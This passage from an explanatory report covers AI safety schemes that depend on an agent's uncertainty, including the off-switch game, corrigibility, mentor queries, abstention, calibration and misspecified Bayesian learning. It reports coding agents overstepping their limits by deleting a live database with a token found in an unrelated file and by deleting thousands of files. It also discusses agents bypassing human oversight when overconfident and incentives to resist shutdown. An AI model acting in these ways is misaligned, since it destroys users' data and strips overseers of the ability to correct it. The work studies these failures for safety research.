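# Safety schemes that depend on an AI's uncertainty, and whether they survive optimization

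## What does it mean for an AI's safety to depend on its uncertainty?

Several proposals for keeping AI systems under human control rely on the system being unsure of itself. In these proposals, an AI agent, meaning a system that acts through tools instead of only answering questions, stops, asks, or lets people switch it off because it takes into account that it may be wrong. Researchers in AI safety have developed such schemes since the mid-2010s, and a simpler related idea, the classifier that may decline to answer, dates from the 1950s. The advantage is that nobody has to list in advance every action the system must not take. The weakness is that these schemes give no protection when the system is confident but mistaken.

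An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows what such doubt would have had to prevent. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credentials problem while working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a block of data at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The data belonged to the live database. The deletion erased the database and its backups within nine seconds, though Railway later restored them.

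Any of three doubts would have stopped the agent before it sent the command. It could have doubted that the user wanted a deletion, since nobody had asked for one. It could have doubted the facts, since it had not checked whether the storage volume served other environments besides staging, as eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports. It could also have doubted its own competence, since it had not read Railway's documentation and, by its own later account, did not understand what it was doing. The agent gave that account in reply to a question from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and a language model's explanation of its earlier conduct is poor evidence of what went on inside it. It may have had some doubt that had no effect, or it may have had none. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported a similar accident in September, in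 which another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

When a step is irreversible, very little doubt is enough to justify asking first. Suppose that asking Crane takes five minutes, that Crane always answers correctly, and that a harmful deletion loses a week, or about 10,000 minutes. If p is the probability that the deletion is harmful, going ahead without asking loses 10,000p minutes on average, so the agent should ask whenever p is above one in 2,000. It should therefore ask if it is 99.9% sure that the deletion is harmless, but not if it is 99.99% sure. If the true probability is lower than 99.99%, the agent can't discover that from its own reasoning.

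### Three families of scheme

One family of schemes uses an agent's uncertainty about what people want to make it defer, which means leaving a decision to a person it could bypass. These schemes represent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) defines the function so that one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. An agent that maximizes a fixed utility function usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, whatever the function is about, because it achieves nothing once it is off.

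Such an agent lacks corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown by people without resisting, evading or manipulating them. The term comes from a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a co-author at Oxford. The paper's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), applies the word to a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite default incentives to resist, and reports that no proposal yet met all of the paper's requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates three of those requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not prevent anyone from pressing it, and it does not try to get anyone to press it. The third is needed because an agent that finds shutdown attractive might alarm people on purpose. Wängberg and colleagues list four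 routes to corrigibility: make the agent indifferent to intervention, keep it ignorant that intervention is possible, make it prefer shutdown, or make it uncertain about its utility function. This report covers only the last route.

In the uncertainty approach, the agent's objective is to maximize a person's utility function, but it isn't told what that function is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the principles that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it begins uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. If a person reaches for the off switch, the agent therefore treats that as evidence that its plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a small formal game in which such an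 agent can do best by leaving its off switch working. They traced this incentive to the agent's uncertainty about the person's preferences and its assumption that the person is good at acting on them. The uncertainty restrains the agent only because it is trying to satisfy the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) fairly objects that the result assumes this aim, and that giving it to an agent is itself a difficult open problem.

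A different kind of uncertainty arises when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. The agent can respond by asking a mentor, a person or trusted policy, what to do. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that most learning theory assumes an agent can make up for any mistake later, whereas a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They give the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can only learn which is which by taking one, so trial and error does not help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) concludes that high-stakes systems need a designated supervisor.

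In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers a query by demonstrating the action they would take in the current state. The agent judges how familiar that state is by its distance from states it has met before, assuming that lessons carry over more reliably between nearby states than between distant ones. Queries must also become rarer over time, or the mentor ends up doing the agent's job. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gives a working example. The researchers recorded what an agent observed in the training version of CoinRun, a simple video game, and fitted the smallest sphere they could around an internal encoding of those observations. In an altered version of the game, they gave each new observation an anomaly score based on its distance from the sphere's centre, and the agent asked for help when the score exceeded a set threshold.

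The remaining family of schemes is abstention, in which a system declines to answer or act because the estimated chance of error is too high. It requires neither a theory of what people want nor a mentor. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes the classic rule, which Chow published in 1957. The system receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and a fixed amount c for declining. If its most probable answer has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is at least 1 − c and decline otherwise. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 90%. A hospital might want c to be small, since a missed tumour is much worse than a second look by a radiologist. The rule is optimal if p is the true probability, which is a strong assumption. The standard shortcut for neural networks is to use the highest output probability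 as p, but Rabanser notes that this value tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognizable inputs.

### From error to doubt to action

Deference, asking a mentor and abstention all require the system to be less confident when it is wrong, and to act differently when it is less confident. The PocketOS accident could have resulted from a failure to meet either condition, and each failure would need a different repair. If the agent had doubts and carried on, its developers needed to make its behaviour depend on its confidence, for instance with a rule that blocks deletions when confidence is below a certain level. That rule would not have stopped the command if the agent had no doubts.

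Connecting doubt to action is the easier half, but Wängberg and colleagues point out that whether an agent defers depends on its confidence in the human's decision as well as its own, so an agent that doubts itself will still go ahead if it doubts the human more.

It is harder to make an AI uncertain in the cases where it is wrong, and making it more uncertain about everything doesn't solve the problem. An agent that asked before every command would never damage a database, but nobody would use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that is overconfident about utilities is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the deference result as requiring both calibrated uncertainty about the objective and a human whose interventions are a reasonably rational guide to it.

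Some evidence suggests that deployed agents ask more questions when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, across about 500,000 interactive sessions, that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments within a task. Finding out whether an agent is unsure in the cases where it is wrong requires comparing its confidence with outcomes, because a count of questions doesn't show this.

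### Putting numbers on doubt

A prior is the probability that an agent gives a hypothesis before it sees a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability it gives the hypothesis afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an agent starts with a prior of 20% that a storage volume also serves the live database. It then sees the word "staging" in the volume's name, which it expects in half of the cases where the volume is shared and in 95% of the cases where it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8), or about 12%. The name lowers the risk somewhat, but it is still far too high to justify deleting the volume. If the prior had been zero, the posterior would also have been zero whatever the evidence, so an agent can apply the theorem correctly and still never reconsider a possibility it ruled out at the start.

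An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table shows two imaginary agents that each make 300 claims.

| Stated confidence | Number of claims | Right, calibrated agent | Right, overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 57 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 85 |

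The bottom row matters most for safety because the overconfident agent is least likely to consult anyone about claims it is 99% confident in. It expects to be wrong about one in a hundred of these claims, but it is wrong about fifteen.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, condenses such a record into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If eight of ten deletions are safe and two are harmful, a forecast of "80% safe" for every one of them scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. A forecast of "99% safe" scores (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) / 10 = 0.196, which is worse, but not by much given the consequences. If the AI must ask before any deletion it is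 less than 95% confident is safe, the 80% forecast leads it to ask ten times, while the 99% forecast leads it to make all ten deletions without asking, including the two harmful ones.

The 80% forecast is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases, but it doesn't distinguish the two harmful ones from the rest. A useful abstention scheme also has to rank cases by confidence, with the likely errors at the bottom. Rabanser shows that the common fixes for poor calibration cannot correct a bad ranking, because they rescale confidence scores after training without changing their order.

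It also matters whether more information would help. Checking the settings resolves doubt about whether a volume is shared, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Doubt about whether a particular customer will cancel tomorrow may remain even after the agent has studied every past booking, and this is called aleatoric uncertainty. Asking someone is useful only for doubt that the person can reduce, whereas abstaining makes sense for either kind. The distinction is somewhat less clear for irreversible actions, because the agent may be able to get the missing data only by taking the action. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points to proposals that exploit this. Even Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, must remain uncertain about its environment, and the proposals use that unavoidable uncertainty to hold very capable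 agents back from dangerous actions that have no precedent.

### Three ways of being confidently wrong

Any imperfect system will sometimes be wrong with high confidence. In the mildest case, these errors follow no particular pattern. A calibrated agent that makes a hundred claims at 99% confidence, for example, will get about one wrong. Designers can plan for this by measuring the error rate on a test set, multiplying it by the harm an error would cause, and deciding whether the result is tolerable, as with the five-minute question above.

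Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later, undermines that calculation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the example of image classifiers, which often tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Such a classifier can do very well on test photographs that resemble its training set, then mistake a land bird in front of a lake for a water bird with no drop in confidence. Rabanser warns that under shift a system may abstain too often or may answer when it should have abstained. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that agents that explore on their own meet unfamiliar inputs especially often. Training on internet-scale data has made fewer inputs unfamiliar, but it cannot cover every combination. Still, a shifted input often differs from the training data in some way that a detector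 might pick up, and the mentor schemes depend on such differences.

Optimization can also select for error. An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value from among many will tend to choose one whose value it overestimates, and training that rewards confident answers can make an AI more confident without making it more accurate. The result is optimized miscalibration, meaning overconfidence that a search or training process has selected for, rather than random error.

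Optimization is the hardest test for schemes that rely on doubt, because good average results are then weak evidence about the action the agent actually takes. A test set may show that only one plan in a thousand is both harmful and free of doubt, but the agent does not pick its plan at random. The safeguard can even contribute to the selection. If every plan that raises a doubt goes to a person for review, any harmful plan that goes ahead unreviewed is one the agent was confident about. Better models may reduce scattered error, but a more powerful search considers more plans and so has more chances to find a mistake.

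Rabanser showed how far training can separate confidence from accuracy. He trained classifiers to report artificially low confidence in a chosen region of inputs while keeping their overall accuracy high, so that an operator could refuse service to certain people and blame uncertainty. The worry about optimized miscalibration is that ordinary search or training will raise confidence without anyone intending it. Rabanser's manipulation was deliberate and lowered confidence, but it shows that overall accuracy can be high while confidence in one region is badly wrong, and a single such region is enough for an optimizer to exploit.

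## Why would an uncertain agent let itself be switched off?

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues lets us calculate when an agent that is unsure what a person wants will wait for her permission and when it will act without it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that the paper grew out of MIRI's work on corrigibility and co-author Stuart Russell's conversations with AI researchers about existential risk. The researchers often said that people can turn a system off. Hadfield-Menell's group thought this overlooked the agent's own incentive to stay switched on.

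### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a robot and a human, and one action that the robot is considering. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, positive if it would leave her better off and negative if worse off. Switching off has a value of zero.

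| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players get the payoff in the table, because the robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility. They differ only in what they know. The human knows U but cannot write down the utility function it comes from, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the game as the second half of a longer exchange. The human first gives the robot some incomplete information about her preferences, perhaps a rough objective, and the robot then chooses among the three options with whatever uncertainty remains.

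In the game, the robot decides whether the human can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that the robot has this choice because the game is meant to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, and an agent can have that incentive only if bypassing is one of its options.

The robot can be uncertain about facts rather than values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know the utility function exactly but lack a fact that the human has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The coding agent at PocketOS, for example, did not know that the storage volume held the live database. The game would treat that ignorance like any other uncertainty about U.

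The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E[...] is an average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot should wait if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it should act when E[U] is above zero and switch itself off when E[U] is below zero.

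Suppose E[U] is positive, so the robot's best guess is to act. Waiting then changes the outcome only when the human presses the switch, so Δ reduces to the average of −U over those cases, multiplied by their probability. The robot gains from waiting if the actions she would stop are harmful on average, so it will wait only if a "no" from her would change its decision. Likewise, a robot that leans towards switching itself off will wait only if a "yes" would change its decision.

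The switch therefore has to give the robot information about whether its action is good. Suppose that lightning, rather than the human, sometimes cuts the power, whether or not the action is good. The robot then learns nothing from a power cut. If the action gets through with probability q, waiting is worth q × E[U], which can't exceed the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get the same result when they treat the human as an ordinary part of the environment that presses the switch at some fixed rate. In MIRI's earlier model, the agent could not learn anything more about its utility function, and its designers could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and shutting itself down.

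### Theorem 1 and the value of information

The central result, Theorem 1, assumes that the human is rational in the narrow sense that she lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. With such a human, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is positive, so waiting is better than either alternative.

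The proof is short. A rational human stops every harmful action and no others, so waiting yields U when U is positive and zero when it is not. Subtracting the value of the best alternative leaves the smaller of two quantities:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The left-hand quantity is the benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the right-hand quantity is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, which proves the first part. If the robot thinks the action's value could be either positive or negative, both quantities are above zero, which proves the second part.

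*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the booking first, Alice approves with probability 60%, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 matches the formula, since a 40% chance of harm times an average harm of 20 is 8.

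Suppose Rob is instead 90% confident that Alice would like the hotel, with values spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to a classic theorem about information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of it in 1967, which Neth restates for an agent that can either choose an action now or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence E is true:

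Σ P(E) × max E[action | E] ≥ max E[action]

The left side is the average value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Learning can't make the agent worse off in expectation because it can always do afterwards what it would have done anyway. In the off-switch game, Rob learns from Alice's yes or no whether U is negative.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and that learning does not itself reduce utility or change the agent's options and goals. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet all of these conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

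### How strong is the incentive?

Theorem 1 guarantees the sign of Δ but not its size. To see how quickly it shrinks, suppose the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a rational human and a positive mean, the incentive to wait is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a given point. The table takes a mean of 1, so that acting at once is worth 1 in the robot's eyes.

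| Standard deviation | Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Incentive to wait (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

All three robots expect the same benefit from acting, and all three prefer to wait, but for the most confident one the advantage of waiting is only about two millionths of that benefit. The game assumes that asking carries no penalty, but in practice there is always at least a small one. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.01, one hundredth of the action's expected value, the robot with a standard deviation of 1 still asks and the one with 0.25 does not. Robots stop asking when their standard deviation is below about 0.58.

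Recent work on agents that ask for clarification accounts for the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that a language-model agent should estimate how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtract a fixed penalty per question, and ask the best one only if the result is above zero. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the agent also subtract the burden on the user of answering. The agent counts the information it would get by acting and being corrected, too, which makes sense when the mistake would be a badly worded paragraph but hardly when it would be a deleted database.

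The penalty for asking a question can determine whether an uncertain agent should consult a human. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must either carry out the repair that fits its diagnosis or ask a human one question before it acts. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, it should ask, because the expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking. At 80% accuracy it should act, because the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8. When the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should ask if its accuracy is below 82%. Raising the penalty to 6 lowers that threshold to 24%, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

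These thresholds apply to the robot's accuracy, which it has to estimate. A robot that is right 40% of the time but believes it is right 80% of the time will act, with an expected loss of 7.0 instead of 5.4.

### When the human makes mistakes

A rational human, in the sense of Theorem 1, allows every good action and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a strong assumption and give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a responsible designer would not let the toddler switch the car off. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not recognize a fault in its driving, let alone respond to one.

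To allow for error, they replace the rational human with a noisily rational one, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how unreliable she is. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her decisions approach coin flips. With β = 1, she lets through an action worth −1 about 27% of the time but one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. (Readers who turn to the thesis should know that Hadfield-Menell defines β the other way round there, so that a high value means a reliable human.)

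Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait for such a human when its belief is Gaussian:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

C is a correction, meaning any case where the human overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The term |μ| × P(C) is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, where |μ| is the strength of the robot's leaning and P(C) is the chance that the human overrides it.

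The other term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random. π′(U) is the slope of the human's response, or how much more likely she is to approve an action when its value rises slightly. The slope is near zero for a human who approves nearly everything, refuses nearly everything, or decides by coin flip, because in each case the robot can learn little about U from her decision. The variance σ² multiplies the slope because her information is more useful to a robot that is less certain about U. The proof applies a standard property of the Gaussian to the definition of Δ: for any smooth function f, E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)].

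Suppose the three robots in the table face a noisily rational human with β = 1, and keep the mean at 1. For the robot with a standard deviation of 1, the average slope is about 0.178 and the probability of a correction is about 30%, so Δ is 0.178 − 0.303, or about −0.13. This robot bypasses the human, though it would ask a rational one. With a standard deviation of 2, the gain outweighs the loss and Δ is about 0.21, so the robot asks. With a standard deviation of 0.25, Δ is about −0.26, because the robot expects to learn almost nothing and to have a good plan stopped more than a quarter of the time. Only a robot with a mean of exactly zero waits however unreliable the human is, because it has no initial preference between acting and switching off for her to overrule.

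Corollary 1 covers the extreme case of a robot that is certain of U. If it is certain that the action is good, Δ equals −U × (1 − π(U)), the value it expects to lose to mistaken shutdowns. If it is certain that the action is bad, Δ equals U × π(U), the harm it expects from mistaken approvals. Neither can be above zero, so waiting can at best tie with the alternative. It does so only if the human is rational, and any chance of human error makes waiting the worse choice.

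Confidence alone therefore doesn't make a robot stop deferring. A robot that is 99.99% sure of its plan still weakly prefers to ask a human who never errs, provided that asking has no downside. It stops deferring when it is confident and believes the human is more likely to get in the way than to help. That is the right conclusion in the toddler's car, but an overconfident robot with a competent supervisor reaches it by the same calculation, and can't tell from that calculation which situation it is in.

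### A threshold of half a percent

The Gaussian simplifies proofs but poorly describes many real decisions, where an action usually helps a little and occasionally does a lot of damage. Wängberg and colleagues similarly criticize both the Gaussian and the noisily rational human, and they extend the game to any belief and any pattern of human error. In their version, the value of waiting depends only on how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case.

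Consider an action that is worth 1 if all goes well and −10 if it turns out to be harmful, which happens with probability p. The human judges wrongly 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 1 − 11p
- proposing and waiting: 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p × (−10) = 0.95 − 1.45p
- switching itself off: 0

Waiting beats acting when p is above 0.05/9.55, or about 0.52%. Below that, the human would lose more on average by wrongly stopping good actions than she would save by stopping bad ones. Waiting beats switching off until p reaches about 66%. The robot should therefore defer over a very wide range of beliefs, and should act without waiting only if it is more than about 99.5% confident that the action is good.

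Now suppose that the true probability of harm is 5%. Deferring is then worth about 0.88 and acting 0.45, so a robot that knew the true probability would defer. But if the robot believes the probability is 0.1%, it values acting at 0.989 and deferring at 0.949, so it acts. It expects acting to be better for its owner by 0.04 per decision, when it is actually worse by 0.43 on average.

If the same robot believed that the human never errs, it would value waiting at 0.999 and would ask, despite being wrong about p by a factor of 50. Its belief in human error is quite accurate in this example, yet that belief makes an otherwise harmless overconfidence harmful. Better supervisors would help only a little. With an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, which is roughly this robot's estimate of p, and a robot with a somewhat lower estimate would bypass even these supervisors.

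The 5% could also come from miscommunication. Neth imagines that Rob hears Alice over a noisy line and sometimes mistakes a yes for a no. The calculation stays the same because it depends on how often the robot's good plans are blocked.

The robot can be worse off for consulting a human who is right 95% of the time because it has to accept the human's decision. This is consistent with Good's theorem, under which free information can't hurt an agent that may ignore it. Suppose the overconfident robot, with its 0.1% estimate, could ask and then do as it liked. After a "no", Bayes' theorem would raise its estimate of harm to about 1.9%, at which acting is still worth about 0.79, so it would act anyway. Asking would therefore make it no safer. A robot that started from the true 5% would move to 50% after a "no", at which acting is worth −4.5, so it would stop.

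A robot's willingness to defer is also a poor measure of how much protection deferring provides, because both depend on which mistakes the human makes. Suppose a supervisor approves every good action but also approves 95% of the bad ones. The robot never loses a good plan by asking, so it has an incentive to defer however small p is. But at the true p of 5%, deferring to this supervisor is worth only 0.475, compared with 0.45 for acting without asking.

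### How much doubt should a designer build in?

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might want to make it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this idea by modeling a designer who programs the robot for a customer she has never met. She knows how the value of the robot's action varies across customers, and the robot gets a noisy signal of what its customer wants. She can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat that signal as less reliable than it is.

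In their simulations, the robot's incentive to wait keeps rising as the standard deviation of its belief increases, but the value it produces for the human peaks when that standard deviation equals that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Beyond that point value falls, and it falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. This happens because the human can only accept or refuse what the robot proposes, and a robot that disregards the evidence about her wishes will tend to propose the wrong thing. The result suggests that securing deference sacrifices more value as an AI's decisions become more complex.

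In the example with the harmful action, if the true probability of harm is 0.1% and the robot believes it is 5%, it asks unnecessarily and loses about 0.04 per decision. The reverse mistake, as shown above, loses about 0.43. Excess doubt therefore does about a tenth as much damage here, and a designer who is unsure of the true probability has good reason to overestimate it. She can't go arbitrarily far, however, because a robot that put the probability of harm at 70% would switch itself off and do nothing.

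Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, reached a related result for a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and does what it thinks she would want. If the human is not perfectly rational, the inferring robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. As the inferring robot learns her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. These results assume that the robot has a correct model of what the human might want. Because real models will have errors, Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

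In the interview with Hadfield-Menell, Filan worried that an agent that weighs each attempt to shut it down against its own confidence offers brittle protection if it is wrong about what people want. Filan preferred an agent that complies even when it thinks shutdown is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that weighing the request is the better policy where the designers have captured what matters for the decision. For example, a self-driving car may do well not to wait for a passenger who has stopped paying attention to the road. Where the designers may have left something out, Hadfield-Menell favoured general deference, at least for a long initial period.

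That reply leaves the decision with the designers, who have to judge how good their model is before the robot can judge anything. In Remark 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose to remedy overconfidence by having designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, which raises the same difficulty. In their simulations, the designer knows the correct posterior and can set the robot's variance to match, but a real designer has to estimate it. If the estimate is too narrow, the robot will sincerely report that asking is not worthwhile.

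## What happens when the agent is certain of the wrong values?

A robot that starts with too narrow a belief about what a person wants can usually correct it by watching her for long enough, provided the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Otherwise, the robot has a misspecified model, and further evidence tends to make it more certain of something false.

### How learning can end in false certainty

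Suppose that Rob, the AI assistant that was booking a hotel for Alice, now suggests restaurants to her. Rob considers only two hypotheses. If Alice likes eating out, she approves 90% of his suggestions and refuses the rest by mistake. If she dislikes it, she approves only 20%, also by mistake. Both hypotheses are false, because Alice's decisions depend on noise, which Rob's model leaves out. She approves every quiet restaurant and refuses every loud one, and 60% of the restaurants Rob suggests happen to be quiet.

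Rob starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' theorem. Each approval multiplies the odds that Alice likes eating out by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each refusal divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the average change in the log odds per answer is

0.6 × ln 4.5 − 0.4 × ln 8 ≈ 0.0707

After 100 answers, the expected log odds that Alice likes eating out are 7.07, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1,200 to 1. After 1,000 answers, they correspond to odds of more than 10³⁰ to 1.

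Outcomes vary widely around that average because each answer moves the odds so much. The table shows where Rob may end up after 100 answers if he values a restaurant booking at 1 when Alice likes eating out and at −1 when she doesn't.

| Approvals out of 100 | Chance | Rob's belief | What Rob does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 or fewer | 30% | At least 39 to 1 that Alice dislikes eating out | Stops suggesting restaurants |
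| Exactly 58 | 7% | About even odds | Keeps asking |
| 59 or more | 62% | At least 32 to 1 that Alice likes eating out | Books without asking |

At even odds, asking is worth 0.35 to Rob, while booking at once and doing nothing are both worth zero. At 1,200 to 1, he calculates that booking at once is worth 0.998 and asking only 0.899, because he expects Alice to refuse one good restaurant in ten by mistake. In fact, she never makes mistakes. If a quiet dinner is worth 1 to her and a loud one −1, she gets an average of 0.6 per suggestion when Rob asks and 0.2 when he books without asking. Rob deferred to Alice when he knew nothing about her but stopped after 100 honest answers, so he no longer receives the answers that might have exposed his error.

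Bayes' theorem doesn't warn Rob, because it only compares his hypotheses with each other. His posteriors add up to 100% however badly both of them fit. The hypothesis that wins in the long run is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how much worse it predicts the data than the true probabilities would:

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

p(x) is the true probability of each answer, and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. D is 0.311 for "likes eating out" and 0.382 for "dislikes eating out", and the difference is the 0.0707 that Rob's log odds gain per answer. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, studied when a posterior concentrates around the false hypothesis with the smallest D, and showed that this requires stronger assumptions than statisticians usually make. *Bayesian inference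 under model misspecification* (2026) explains that the posterior remains valid in such cases for someone who accepts the logarithmic score behind D as the right measure of fit, though it is not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

Scientists run into the same problem. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses of DNA so often give an evolutionary tree a probability close to 100%, even when different assumptions lead to conflicting trees. Their simplest case is a fair coin with two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, each hypothesis's posterior probability lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of runs, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1% of them. When Yang and Zhu changed the 40% to 42%, the posterior eventually favoured that hypothesis, which is closer to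 the truth, but after 1,000 tosses the worse one still had more than 99% of the probability in about 15% of runs. They write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large difference.

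Rob could catch his error by checking whether his favourite hypothesis fits the data. If Alice liked eating out in his sense, he should have seen about 90 approvals, and the chance of seeing 60 or fewer would be about three in a quadrillion. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a subtler check, using a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. The agent's posterior may look settled at any one moment, but it keeps swinging between the two hypotheses far more than an agent with a correct model should expect.

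The paper also studies a remedy that gives each observation less weight by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by how well the resulting beliefs predict. With a power of 0.1, Rob's expected log odds after 100 answers correspond to odds of only about 2 to 1, and he would go on asking. But if the power stays at 0.1, he still reaches 1,200 to 1 after 1,000 answers, instead of the 100 it takes at full weight. Giving the evidence less weight delays his certainty but doesn't add noise to his list of things Alice might care about.

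### What models of people leave out

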